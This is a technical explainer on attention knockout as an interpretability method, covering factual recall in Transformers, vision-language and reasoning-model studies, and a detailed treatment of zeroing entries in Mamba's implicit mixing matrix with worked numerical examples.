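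In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) marked by hand the words that express the relation, such as "religion" in "The main religion practiced in United States is". To test the relation's role, they blocked only those words instead of all non-subject tokens. Their dataset contains 2,862 facts in six languages. In Llama-3.2-3B, with a window of six layers, blocking the relation or the subject caused substantial drops in layers 10 to 20. The curves for English and non-English prompts were very similar.

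Despite this similarity, recall can work better in some of these languages than in others. The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. When Lu and colleagues projected the last token's vector at layer 16 onto the vocabulary, the top-ranked word described the relation in 43.30% of English prompts, compared with 32.65% of the others. Relative change can hide such a gap because it divides by the starting probability. A path can lie in the same layers in every language but carry less information in some of them.

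They then removed the five attention heads that mattered most for each type of English question. This lowered accuracy on non-English prompts the model had answered correctly, but had little effect on those it had answered incorrectly. The failures appear to occur when the model makes too little use of the heads it relies on in English.

The first step also appears to vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the last subject token. That study also uses "knockout", but to mean blocking the whole output of an attention layer or MLP, so its result is about how the subject's vector forms and doesn't show when the last token reads it.

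Attention knockout can also help explain what MLPs do. If blocking an edge changes an MLP's output, the MLP must have been using information that attention brought in. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) applies this to questions with several correct answers, where a model has to recall a new answer without repeating earlier ones. To separate recall from avoiding repetition, the study blocks the last token from reading the subject or the previous answers and compares the MLP outputs with and without the block.

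### When the information takes a detour

In factual recall, blocking only the last token is enough to expose the main path from the subject, but *Back to the Question* provides a case where it is not enough. The study gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about one picture, shown together with five irrelevant pictures. The model got a question right only if it chose the correct answer wherever that answer appeared among the options. The irrelevant pictures lowered accuracy even when the prompt named the relevant one.

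The researchers ran the knockouts on two groups of questions from five benchmarks: 2,323 that the model had answered correctly without distractors but incorrectly with them, and 4,118 that it had answered correctly in both cases. All the blocks in the following table cover layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28, counted from 0.

| Block | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| All other positions cannot read the distractors | 56% | 5% |
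| The text after the images cannot read the distractors | 47% | 5% |
| The last token cannot read the distractors | 3% | 2% |
| No image can read anything that comes before it | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the text tokens from attending to the distractors, the irrelevant pictures, corrected roughly 1,090 answers and broke about 210. Blocking only the last token from attending to them had almost no effect, even when the block covered all 28 layers. Information from the distractors therefore seems to reach the last token through the question and the answer options. Blocking only the last token, as in the original experiments on factual recall, could have led a researcher to conclude that the distractors do not affect the answer.

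The text block repaired 19% of the errors when applied to layers 0 to 8, 47% when applied to layers 9 to 17 and 7% when applied to layers 18 to 27. It repaired 57% when applied to all layers, so the middle third accounts for most of the effect.

In the last row of the table, stopping the images from attending to earlier ones repaired about 230 answers but broke about 2,350. Counting only the repairs would have made this block seem mildly useful. The comparison with the text block is not entirely fair, because the image block also applied to the relevant picture and cut the images off from the opening of the prompt, which contains an attention sink. Some of the damage may come from losing access to that opening rather than from losing information exchanged between pictures.

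It is also unclear how many repairs would occur by chance. The model got the questions in the first group wrong under a strict criterion, so a small disturbance could make some of the answers correct again. Blocking only the last token repaired 3%, which is a rough estimate of this chance rate, and blocking the text repaired far more. The knockouts were tested on only one model, but the pattern held across the benchmarks, with repair rates between 44% and 54%.

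*From Vision to Language* (2026) also found that images influence the answer through particular parts of the text. In two models, performance fell most when attention from the words of the candidate answers to the visual input was blocked. The original questions were in Italian, so the researchers repeated the experiments with English translations of 200 questions from each of three subsets. The main trends remained, although questions about time showed a partly different pattern and verbs seemed to matter less.

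### Blocking one step of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used attention knockout to find which earlier sentences a later one depends on. They chose ten mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves 25–75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

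For each sentence, the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. They kept the solution's text fixed and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from their original values at each later token (the KL divergence). Averaging these values over the tokens of each later sentence gives a table of how strongly each sentence depends on each earlier one.

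In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gives 20, then proposes checking this in sentence 12. It converts the number to decimal, gets 19 binary digits and points out the discrepancy in sentence 43. In sentence 66, it explains that the first answer wrongly counted a leading zero. The knockouts showed strong links from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, and from 43 to 65, where the model returns to the discrepancy. These links match how a reader would understand the argument.

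Bogdan and colleagues worried that hiding a whole sentence puts the model in a situation unlike its training, so they compared the results with a method that does not alter attention. They had the model rewrite the rest of the solution 100 times from just before a given sentence. They then measured how much less often a later sentence appeared when the model had replaced the given sentence with one of different meaning. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since rewriting also captures indirect effects and involves chance. Even so, the agreement is too weak to confirm any individual link.

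Blocking attention from all later tokens to a sentence in every layer closes all of the sentence's routes through the model, but it doesn't change the later text. If a later sentence repeats a number from the blocked one, the model can still get the number from there. The measured effect therefore excludes any information the model repeated later.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, removed this limitation by letting the model write a new continuation with the block in place. The task was multi-digit addition, where the steps that matter are easy to identify because each column may pass a carry to the next. Dalton compared Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning, after further training on preferences between answers, and after final reinforcement learning. All three versions continued from the same partial solution,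 written by the final model. Dalton used problems that the model solved without a block and counted how often blocking changed the digit in the relevant column.

Blocking a step that uses a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1" for the hundreds, changed the digit barely more often than blocking a random step. Dalton suspected that the model could still get the carry from the previous step, where it had computed the tens. Blocking both steps together disrupted the final model significantly more than blocking a random pair. For the model after supervised fine-tuning, the difference was in the same direction but within the margin of uncertainty.

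The two-step block also changed other digits and sometimes affected whether the model finished its answer, so the missing carry cannot explain all of the disruption. Dalton also measured effects with the text held fixed, as Bogdan and colleagues had done. Steps involving carries influenced later predictions more after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning. However, the preference-trained model's solutions did not bring the gain in accuracy that the final model's did, so a model can depend more on its written steps without those steps being more useful.

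Researchers have also begun to use such measurements to make models smaller. *OBC-Prune* (2026) blocks each sentence of a solution in turn and measures the average change at all later tokens. It then subtracts the average effect of all preceding sentences, because an early sentence can influence more of the text than a late one, and uses the result to give each sentence a weight. These weights guide pruning, the removal of parts of a network that contribute little.

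## The mixing matrix inside Mamba and how an entry is zeroed

A Transformer computes a mixing matrix in every attention head, so a researcher can block an edge by editing that matrix. A Mamba layer normally produces its outputs without forming such a matrix. To block an edge there, the researcher has to compute the matrix that would give the same outputs, set the chosen entry to zero, and use the edited matrix in place of the layer's usual steps.

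### The Mamba block

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built their language model from a single type of block, which replaces both the attention layer and the MLP. Each block reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. In between, it carries out seven steps:

1. Input projection: a matrix multiplication turns the vector at each position into one twice as long. Each number in the longer vector belongs to one channel.
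2. Short convolution: in each channel, the block replaces the value at a position with a weighted sum of that value and the few before it.
3. SiLU: this function multiplies each value by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the value.
4. SSM: each channel updates its state and computes an output from it.
5. Skip term: the block adds the channel's current input to this output, multiplied by a learned constant *D*.
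6. Gate: a second projection of the block's input, also passed through SiLU, multiplies the result channel by channel.
7. Output projection: another matrix multiplication brings the vector back to the width of the residual stream.

Only the convolution and the SSM move information between positions. Knockout acts on the SSM, so the convolution stays open as a short-range route.

The SSM keeps a separate state for each channel, a list of *N* numbers that starts at zero. At token *t*, it updates the state *h* and computes the output *y*:

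$$h_t = \bar A_t\,h_{t-1} + \bar B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's value after SiLU. The decay $\bar A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, the write $\bar B_t$ controls how strongly the current token enters the state, and the read $C_t$ turns the state into an output.

In earlier SSMs of this family, the decay, write and read were the same for every token. In Mamba, they depend on the current one. The block computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ and two vectors, $B_t$ and $C_t$, from the values at position *t*. The decay and write are then

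$$\bar A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad \bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t.$$

*A* consists of negative numbers, so every decay lies between 0 and 1. The model learns these numbers in training, and they don't vary with the text. If *A* is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and makes the write 0.1 times $B_t$, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and makes the write twice $B_t$. A large step size therefore replaces most of the old state with information from the current token, and a small one keeps most of the old state and largely ignores the token. Gu and Dao mention fillers such as "um" as input that a model should be able to ignore.

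Gu and Dao's paper prints a more complicated formula for the write, but *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the released code for both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses $\Delta_t B_t$. With *A* = −1 and a step size of 0.5, the printed formula gives a write of 0.39 times $B_t$, while the code gives 0.5 times $B_t$. A researcher who builds the matrix needs to follow the code, because otherwise the rebuilt layer would differ from the trained one even before the researcher blocks anything.

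### From the recurrence to a matrix

The state after three tokens shows where the matrix comes from. Substituting each update into the next gives, with the latest token first,

$$h_3 = \bar B_3 x_3 + \bar A_3 \bar B_2 x_2 + \bar A_3 \bar A_2 \bar B_1 x_1.$$

Each earlier input appears once, multiplied by its own write and by every decay since. Multiplying the state by the read gives the output as a weighted sum of the inputs, just as in attention. Ali and colleagues derive the general form, in which the weight with which reader *i* reads from source *j* is

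$$M_{ij} = C_i\,(\bar A_i\,\bar A_{i-1} \cdots \bar A_{j+1})\,\bar B_j \qquad \text{for } j \le i,$$

and zero for later sources. On the diagonal, where a token reads from itself, there is no decay and the entry is $C_i \bar B_i$.

This example uses the first three tokens of "Beats Music is owned by" and a channel whose state is a single number. The inputs, writes, decays and reads are made up.

| | "Beats" | "Music" | "is" |
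|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Write | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Decay | – | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Read | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State after the token | 3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At "Music", half of the old state survives and the token adds 2 × 1, which gives 3.5. At "is", the state becomes 0.8 × 3.5 + 1 × 2 = 4.8. All the reads are 1, so the outputs equal the states. The matrix for the same computation is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 2 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

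In the last row, the weight on "Beats" is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, because its contribution has decayed twice. The weight on "Music" is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The output at "is" is 0.4 × 3 + 1.6 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.8, as before. To block "is" from reading "Music", the researcher replaces 1.6 with zero, and the output falls to 3.2.

In a real model, each channel's state has several numbers, and in Mamba-1 each number has its own decay. The numbers don't affect one another during the update, so the formula applies to each separately, and the matrix entry is the sum of the results. An entry close to zero can therefore be the sum of large contributions that cancel out.

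### The intervention

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, used this matrix to carry attention knockout over to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. The windows and the measurement of relative change are the same as for a Transformer, and most of their experiments use windows of nine layers. Within each layer of the window, the SSM step becomes:

```
ssm_with_knockout(x, readers, sources):
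    compute the decay, write and read at every token, as usual
    for each channel (in Mamba-2, for each head):
        for each pair of tokens i, j with j <= i:
            M[i, j] = read[i] * (decay[i] * ... * decay[j+1]) * write[j]
        for each reader i and each source j:
            M[i, j] = 0
        y = M x
    add the skip term and continue with the gate
```

With no sources to block, this gives the same output as the original layer, apart from rounding, which makes it easy to check.

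Endy and colleagues print the formula for Mamba-1 with the indices in a different order, and copying it would give wrong values. They take *i* to be no later than *j* but combine the read of token *i* with the write of token *j*, so the earlier token would read from the later one. Their product of decays also includes both end points, whereas it should start after the source. For "Music" and "is" in the example, the printed formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 instead of 1.6. This appears to be a slip in notation, because they describe their experiments as blocking the last token from reading earlier ones, and their account of Mamba-2 puts the reading token first.

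The matrix *M* describes only the SSM. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, derive one for most of the block by multiplying four matrices:

$$H = G\,M\,S\,K$$

*K* contains the convolution weights, *S* the factors that SiLU applies, and *G* the gate values. These letters differ from the paper's. *G* and *S* are diagonal, so they rescale the values at each position without mixing positions. The gate multiplies each row of *M* by a single number, so the proportions between sources in that row stay the same.

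*K* mixes positions, so an entry of *M* connects the reading position to the convolved value at the source position, which already includes a little of the preceding tokens. Zimerman and colleagues found that *H* gave better explanations of model predictions than *M* alone. Endy and colleagues zero entries of *M*, which is simpler but doesn't block the source information that the convolution has already passed to neighbouring positions.

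The skip term is also outside *M*, though *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) includes it by adding *D* to each diagonal entry. If *D* is 0.5 in the example, the full output at "is" becomes 4.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.8. Zeroing the diagonal entry of *M* to block the token from reading itself removes 2, but the skip term still contributes 1. The token also still affects the gate, and the residual stream still carries its vector around the block. Blocking self-reading in Mamba therefore removes very little beyond what the token contributes to its own output through the state.

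### One reader or all later readers

Zeroing an entry changes what one token reads without changing the state. A different intervention removes the source's write, so the source never enters the state. We can compare the two by adding the fourth token, "owned". It has an input, write and read of 1 and a decay of 0.5, so its normal output is 0.5 × 4.8 + 1 = 3.4.

| Intervention | Output at "Beats" | "Music" | "is" | "owned" |
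|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Zero the entry from "Music" to "is" | 3 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Remove the write of "Music" | 3 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Both interventions lower the output at "is" to 3.2. Setting the entry to zero doesn't change what "Music" contributes to the output at "owned". Removing the write also lowers the outputs at "Music" and "owned", because it sets the whole column for "Music" to zero. The table covers only one layer. In later layers, the changed output at "is" can affect "owned" under either intervention.

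In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) blocked information from a source token in a Mamba-1 model with 2.8 billion parameters. In ten consecutive layers, they replaced the vector that enters the convolution at that token with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Under this mean ablation, the source token still adds something to the state, but nothing specific to the prompt. The ablation also blocks the path through the convolution, which zeroing an entry of *M* leaves open.

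The disadvantage is that every later token loses access to the source, as with value zeroing in a Transformer. If blocking "Music" makes "Apple" less likely, the prediction may have depended on the last token, "by", reading "Music" directly, or on "is" and "owned" reading it first. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and avoid strong claims about the role of the last token.

They had first tried to block a single reader by subtracting the source's contribution from the reader's SSM output, but the model could often still refer to the source in tasks that involved copying or recalling facts. They attribute this to the convolution, which spans four tokens in their model, so the three tokens after the source also carry some of its information.

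Within a layer, subtracting the source's contribution is the same operation as setting its matrix entry to zero, although Endy and colleagues present their method as a way around this difficulty. In the example, 4.8 − 1.6 × 1 is also 3.2. The two teams differed mainly in what they expected of the intervention. Sharma and colleagues wanted it to remove the source's information from the reader, which it did not do. Endy and colleagues wanted to know whether it would produce drops like those in Transformers. Blocking one path can produce such drops even if some information still reaches the reader through others.

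### How zeroing differs from masking attention

Mamba has no softmax, so zeroing an entry leaves the other weights in the row unchanged, whereas masking an entry before the softmax in attention raises them. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) notes that Mamba uses a decay that fades out older tokens instead of normalizing the weights as attention does. In the example, setting the weight on "Music" to zero leaves the other two weights at 0.4 and 1. The closest equivalent in attention is zeroing a weight after the softmax.

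The difference can even change the direction of the effect. Suppose an attention head's weights were the last row of *M* divided by its total of 3, or about 0.13, 0.53 and 0.33. With the inputs 3, 1 and 2 as values, the head's output is 1.6. Masking "Music" raises the other two weights to 0.29 and 0.71 and the output to 2.29. In Mamba, blocking the same source lowers the output from 4.8 to 3.2. The attention output rises because "Music" has the smallest value, so giving its weight to the others increases the average.

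Endy and colleagues blocked attention in GPT-2 with the code of Geva and colleagues, which masks entries before the softmax, but in Mamba they zeroed entries directly. Differences between the two models' curves could therefore come partly from the different interventions. This risk is greatest for the first token, which is often an attention sink in GPT-2, so masking it shifts a lot of weight to other tokens. Zeroing GPT-2's weights after the softmax would make the comparison closer.

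Mamba may also concentrate on the first token. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat et al., 2026) reports that this concentration grows with depth in Falcon-Mamba-7B and dominates in its later layers. Blocking the first token in Mamba would remove its contribution without increasing the weights on other tokens.

Entries in Mamba's matrix can also be negative, which attention weights never are. The decay is always positive, but the product of the read and the write can have either sign. Nguyen and colleagues explain that mathematical results that rely on positive attention weights therefore don't carry over to Mamba. If the write of "Music" were −2 in the example, its entry in the last row would be −1.6 and the output at "is" would be 1.2 − 1.6 + 2 = 1.6. Zeroing the entry would then raise the output to 3.2. Later steps can reverse the sign again, so a negative entry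 doesn't necessarily mean that the source is evidence against the correct answer.

Mamba-1 has one matrix per channel, whereas attention has one per head. Ali and colleagues compare a small image model that has 384 Mamba channels per layer with one that has three attention heads per layer. The channels of a Mamba-1 layer share the same $B_t$ and $C_t$ and differ only in *A* and the step size, so their matrices have a common pattern but fade at different rates. Endy and colleagues usually block an edge in all channels at once, as Geva and colleagues block it in all heads.

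### Mamba-2

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced Mamba-2, whose SSM is simpler and closer to attention. It groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, and all the numbers in a head's states decay at the same rate. The decay at each token is therefore a single number $a_t$, which can move to the front of the formula:

$$M_{ij} = (a_i\,a_{i-1} \cdots a_{j+1})\,(C_i \cdot \bar B_j)$$

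The second factor compares the reader with the source, as the score between two tokens does in attention. $C_i$ corresponds to what Transformer researchers call the query, $\bar B_j$ to the key and $x_j$ to the value. The first factor depends only on the decays between the two positions. Dao and Gu collect these factors in a matrix *L*, which acts as a mask:

$$M = L \circ (C \bar B^{\top})$$

The circle stands for multiplying matching entries. *L* lets a token read each earlier position to a degree that depends on the text in between, whereas a causal mask lets it read each one fully or not at all. If every decay were 1, *L* would be a causal mask and the layer would perform linear attention, a form of attention without the softmax. In the example, the last row of *L* is (0.4, 0.8, 1) and the products of read and write are (1, 2, 1), so the weights are again 0.4, 1.6 and 1.

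Mamba-1 does not allow this separation because the numbers in a state can decay at different rates. Suppose a source writes (1, 1) to a state of two numbers, and every reader has the read (1, −1). The source's own entry is 1 − 1 = 0. If the two numbers are then multiplied by decays of 0.9 and 0.1, the entry for the next reader is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In Mamba-2, both numbers would decay at the same rate, so the entry would stay at zero for every reader.

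All the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one matrix, as in an attention head. With 64 channels per head, a layer with 2,048 channels has 32 matrices in Mamba-2, compared with 2,048 in Mamba-1. The knockout procedure is the same in both versions.

Dao and Gu also added an extra normalization after the gate in Mamba-2, because larger models tended to become unstable in training. It divides the values in a group of channels by a measure of their overall size. Zeroing an entry of *M* changes that size, so the normalization rescales every channel in the group, including those to which the blocked source contributed nothing.

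Suppose a group has two channels with values of 4.8 and 1.4 after the gate, and the normalization divides them by their root mean square, which is 3.54. Blocking "Music" lowers the first value to 3.2 and leaves the second unchanged, so the root mean square falls to 2.47.

| | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalization, no block | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Before normalization, "Music" blocked | 3.2 | 1.4 |
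| After normalization, no block | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| After normalization, "Music" blocked | 1.30 | 0.57 |

The block removed a third of the first value, but after normalization that value is only about 5% lower than without the block. The second value is over 40% higher, although "Music" contributed nothing to it. If a block shrank all the values in a group by the same proportion, normalization would cancel its effect completely.

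Zeroing an entry can therefore rescale the rest of a Mamba-2 layer's output, even though the layer has no softmax. In attention, the remaining weights can only grow, and each head has its own scaling factor. Mamba-2 applies one factor to a whole group of channels, and that factor can also shrink them, for instance when the blocked source had been cancelling out another one.

Methods that only attribute an output to its sources can avoid this problem. Pitorro and Treviso treat the scaling factor as fixed at its value from the normal run, which keeps the tokens' shares in proportion. A knockout reruns the model, so the factor changes too. A researcher could hold it at its original value during the blocked run to separate the effect of losing the source from the effect of the rescaling.

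Lahoti and colleagues' Mamba-3 changes the recurrence again so that each update adds part of the previous token's input along with the current token's. "Music" therefore enters the state both at its own position and at "is". A matrix entry combines both contributions, so zeroing it still blocks information from the source to one position. Removing the source for all later positions requires removing both writes. Together with other changes, this update lets Mamba-3 omit the short convolution.

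### What it costs to build the matrix

Mamba's standard code doesn't construct the mixing matrix, so there are no entries to edit. Gu and Dao's version for Mamba-1 loads the parameters into a small, fast part of the GPU's memory, runs the recurrence there and returns only the outputs, without storing the states of all the tokens. For Mamba-2, Endy and colleagues had to rewrite the SSM layer to construct the matrix explicitly.

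Changing the decays, writes or reads wouldn't be enough, because every later token reads from the same state. In the example, "is" would need a state without "Music", while "owned" would need one that includes it. Dao and Gu show that a state of *N* numbers can produce only matrices in which every block of entries on or below the diagonal has rank at most *N*. With a one-number state, the rows of such a block are multiples of each other. The rows for "Music" and "is" begin with (0.5, 2) and (0.4, 1.6), and the second pair is 0.8 times the first. After the knockout the second pair is (0.4, 0), so no recurrence with a one-number state could produce the new matrix.

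Computing the matrix explicitly gives up Mamba's main advantage, that computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A text of *T* tokens has *T*(*T* + 1)/2 pairs of reader and source, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the work. This hardly matters for factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which has 15 pairs if each word is one token. Dao and Gu note that the matrix form can even be faster than the recurrence for short texts, because GPUs are very efficient at multiplying matrices. Their Mamba-2 algorithm uses this by splitting the text into blocks (64 tokens in their sample code), computing each block in matrix form and passing only the state from one block to the next.

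Longer texts take much more memory and computation, especially in Mamba-1. Pitorro and Treviso give the example of a 370-million-parameter model with 48 layers and a residual stream of width 1,024. The input projection doubles this to 2,048 channels, so the model has about 98,000 matrices. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each matrix has a million entries, and storing one layer's matrices at four bytes per entry would take about 8 GB. With Mamba-2's shared matrices and heads of 64 channels, a layer of the same width would need about 0.13 GB. Processing a few channels at a time saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of calculations.

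Many experiments don't need the full matrix. If only the last token is blocked from reading, its row is enough, and a row grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A researcher can also run the recurrence twice in each layer, once normally and once without the writes of the blocked sources. The blocked readers take their outputs from the second run, and all other tokens take theirs from the first. In the table of four tokens above, "is" would take 3.2 from the bottom row and the others would take their values from the top row, exactly as if the entry had been zeroed. This works whenever all the blocked readers lose the same sources, as when a researcher blocks a whole subject or sentence. The full matrix is necessary only for displaying all the weights or for blocking a different set of sources for each of many readers.

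## Routes that a zeroed entry leaves open in Mamba

When Sharma and colleagues in effect zeroed the entry linking one token to a later one, their Mamba model could often still access the earlier token's information at the later position. They attributed this to the short convolution. They don't report how often it happened or in how many layers they zeroed the entry, so the size of the effect is unknown. However, their explanation follows from the architecture and applies to any Mamba model with a short convolution.

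### How the convolution spreads a token

The convolution comes before the SSM in every block. If $a_t$ is a channel's value at token *t* before the convolution, and $w_0$ to $w_3$ are the channel's four learned weights, the SSM receives

$$x_t = \text{SiLU}(w_0\,a_t + w_1\,a_{t-1} + w_2\,a_{t-2} + w_3\,a_{t-3}).$$

(The model also adds a learned constant before SiLU.) Token *k* therefore contributes to four inputs of the SSM, at positions *k* to *k* + 3. An entry of the mixing matrix connects the reader to only one of these inputs, so zeroing the entry for *k* leaves the routes through the other three open.

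The table below shows the overlap for "Beats Music is owned by", with one token per word, when a researcher blocks "by" from reading both subject tokens.

| SSM input at | Tokens it contains | Can "by" still read it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Beats" | "Beats" | No |
| "Music" | "Beats", "Music" | No |
| "is" | "Beats", "Music", "is" | Yes |
| "owned" | "Beats", "Music", "is", "owned" | Yes |
| "by" | "Music", "is", "owned", "by" | Yes |

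All three inputs that remain open contain part of the subject. "Music" is three tokens before "by", so it is part of the last token's own input. "Beats" is one token too far back for that, but it still reaches "by" through the inputs at "is" and "owned".

A source can enter the reader's own input only if it is at most three tokens away, but it can leak through the tokens after it to a reader at any distance. A reader fifty tokens later can still receive the input at "is", which contains "Music", although the contribution has decayed by then.

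In the previous section's example, the reader was "is", and the inputs at "Beats", "Music" and "is" were 3, 1 and 2. Zeroing the entry for "Music" lowered the output from 4.8 to 3.2. Those inputs are values after the convolution, so if "Music" contributed 0.5 to the input of 2 at "is", it still contributes 0.5 to the output of 3.2 after being blocked.

Sharma and colleagues considered subtracting these remnants too, but SiLU makes them hard to calculate exactly. Suppose "Music" and "is" each contribute 1 to the sum inside SiLU. SiLU of 2 is 1.76, but SiLU of 1 is 0.73, so the separate results for the two tokens add up to only 1.46. The remaining 0.30 comes from combining the tokens and can't be attributed to either one alone.

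The leak can also extend over several layers. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) notes that the convolutions in *L* layers together reach back about 4*L* tokens. The exact number is 3*L* + 1, including the current token, because each layer after the first adds only three. Nine layers therefore cover 28 tokens, more than many factual prompts contain. *Stuffed Mamba* assumes that the convolution holds much less information about the context than the SSM's state does, and largely leaves it out of the analysis. That seems reasonable for the amount of information, but a factual prediction may need only a little, such as which company the prompt names.

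The exact reach depends on the trained weights. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 model, the weight for the token three positions back is always zero. They suspect a bug in the training code. In that model, "Music" would still be part of the inputs at "is" and "owned", but not at "by".

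The convolution also affects the mixing matrix. Mamba-1 computes each token's step size, write vector and read vector from the blended values, so "Music" influences how strongly "is" and "owned" enter the state and how "by" reads from it. Pitorro and Treviso describe Mamba-2 as computing these parameters from the block's input instead, but Lahoti and colleagues point out that models often apply the short convolution to the write and read vectors too.

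### A blocked token still controls the decay

Even without a convolution, zeroing an entry would not remove all of a token's influence within the layer. The entry for an earlier source *j* contains the decay of every token after *j*, up to and including the reader. If the blocked token *k* lies between *j* and the reader *i*, this product includes $\bar A_k$:

$$M_{ij} = C_i\,(\bar A_i \cdots \bar A_k \cdots \bar A_{j+1})\,\bar B_j \qquad \text{for } j < k < i.$$

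Zeroing $M_{ik}$ doesn't change $M_{ij}$. The blocked token therefore still determines how much of the earlier text reaches the reader.

In the worked example, "Music" has a decay of 0.5, which still halves the contribution of "Beats" after the knockout. To remove "Music" from the recurrence altogether, the researcher would set its decay to 1 and its write to 0, which would leave the state unchanged at 3. The output at "is" would then be 0.8 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 4.4.

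| Intervention | Weight on "Beats" | Weight on "Music" | Weight on "is" | Output at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Zero the entry from "Music" to "is" | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Remove "Music" from the recurrence | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 4.4 |

The knockout lowers the output by 1.6, but removing the token lowers it by only 0.4, because "Music" adds 1.6 through its write and takes away 1.2 by weakening "Beats". The two interventions can also have opposite effects. If the input at "Music" were 0.5 instead of 1, the normal output would be 4.0. The knockout would still lower it to 3.2, but removing the token would raise it to 4.4.

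The model can nearly remove a token in this way itself. In the formulas used in Mamba's code and also given in *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a step size of zero produces a decay of 1 and a write of 0. The model's step sizes are always positive, but they can come close to zero for tokens that barely affect its state. Zeroing an entry instead keeps the decay from a large step size but discards the corresponding write.

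Zeroing an attention weight after the softmax has a similar effect, because the blocked token's score still lowers the other weights. In Mamba, however, the blocked token affects only the weights on earlier tokens.

Each decay is a single number that shrinks part of the state, but a layer has many of them. In *Ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*, Danielle and Paulo give an example in which the layer compresses each token's vector to 64 numbers and computes 2,048 step sizes from them, one per channel. The pattern of step sizes could therefore convey a lot about the token by determining which channels keep earlier information. Mamba-2 can convey less this way because all the channels in a head share one decay. With heads of 64 channels, a layer of the same width has 32 decays per token.

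A blocked token's decay matters only if unblocked tokens come before it. "Beats Music" opens its prompt, so when a researcher blocks both words, their decays no longer affect anything that "by" reads. In "The main religion practiced in United States is", the subject comes later, so even when "United States" is blocked, its decay can still affect how much of "religion" survives in the state.

Blocking the relation in "Beats Music is owned by" leaves a more important route open. The decays at "is" and "owned" still apply to everything the state holds about "Beats Music", so these words could help determine which information about the subject reaches "by", even though their own information is blocked from reaching it. A small drop after this block would not show that the relation is unimportant in those layers. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Endy and colleagues measured the size of this effect.

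A researcher can correct the decay for a single reader in Mamba-2 by dividing that reader's entries for all sources before the blocked token by the blocked token's decay. In the example, 0.4 / 0.5 gives the required weight of 0.8. In Mamba-1, the researcher has to divide separately for each number in the state, before summing the products into a matrix entry. It is numerically safer to run the recurrence a second time with the blocked token's step size set to zero, and take only the chosen reader's output from that run.

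### Evidence that models use the convolution

The convolution leak matters only if the convolution carries information needed for the prediction. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* with associative recall, a task in which a model is given key-value pairs followed by one of the keys and has to produce the matching value. For example, the answer to "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is "3". They trained small models from scratch on sequences of 32 pairs, with a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols.

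The best Mamba model tested gave the correct answer an average probability of 90.3%. Mamba could also learn the task with a convolution that covered only two tokens, but performance fell to almost zero with a one-token convolution or none at all.

To trace the information, Arora and colleagues replaced the relevant key with another one, which made the model lose the answer, and then restored individual internal values. In most of the Mamba models, restoring the input to the second layer brought the answer back only at the final key. That result would fit a one-step lookup in the first layer, but interventions inside the layer showed an intermediate step. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to a meaningful degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the *next* key. In the example, the next key is "F", and the SSM's input at that position can contain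 both "C" and "3". The SSM then retrieves the pair from there.

Attention knockout on such a model could easily mislead a researcher. If the final "C" were blocked from reading the earlier "C" and "3", it could still read "F", so the model could probably still answer, and the researcher might conclude that it doesn't use the pair. Blocking the final "C" from reading "F" would probably prevent a correct answer and suggest that the model relies on an unrelated key. Arora and colleagues didn't run these knockouts, but both outcomes would follow from where they found the information.

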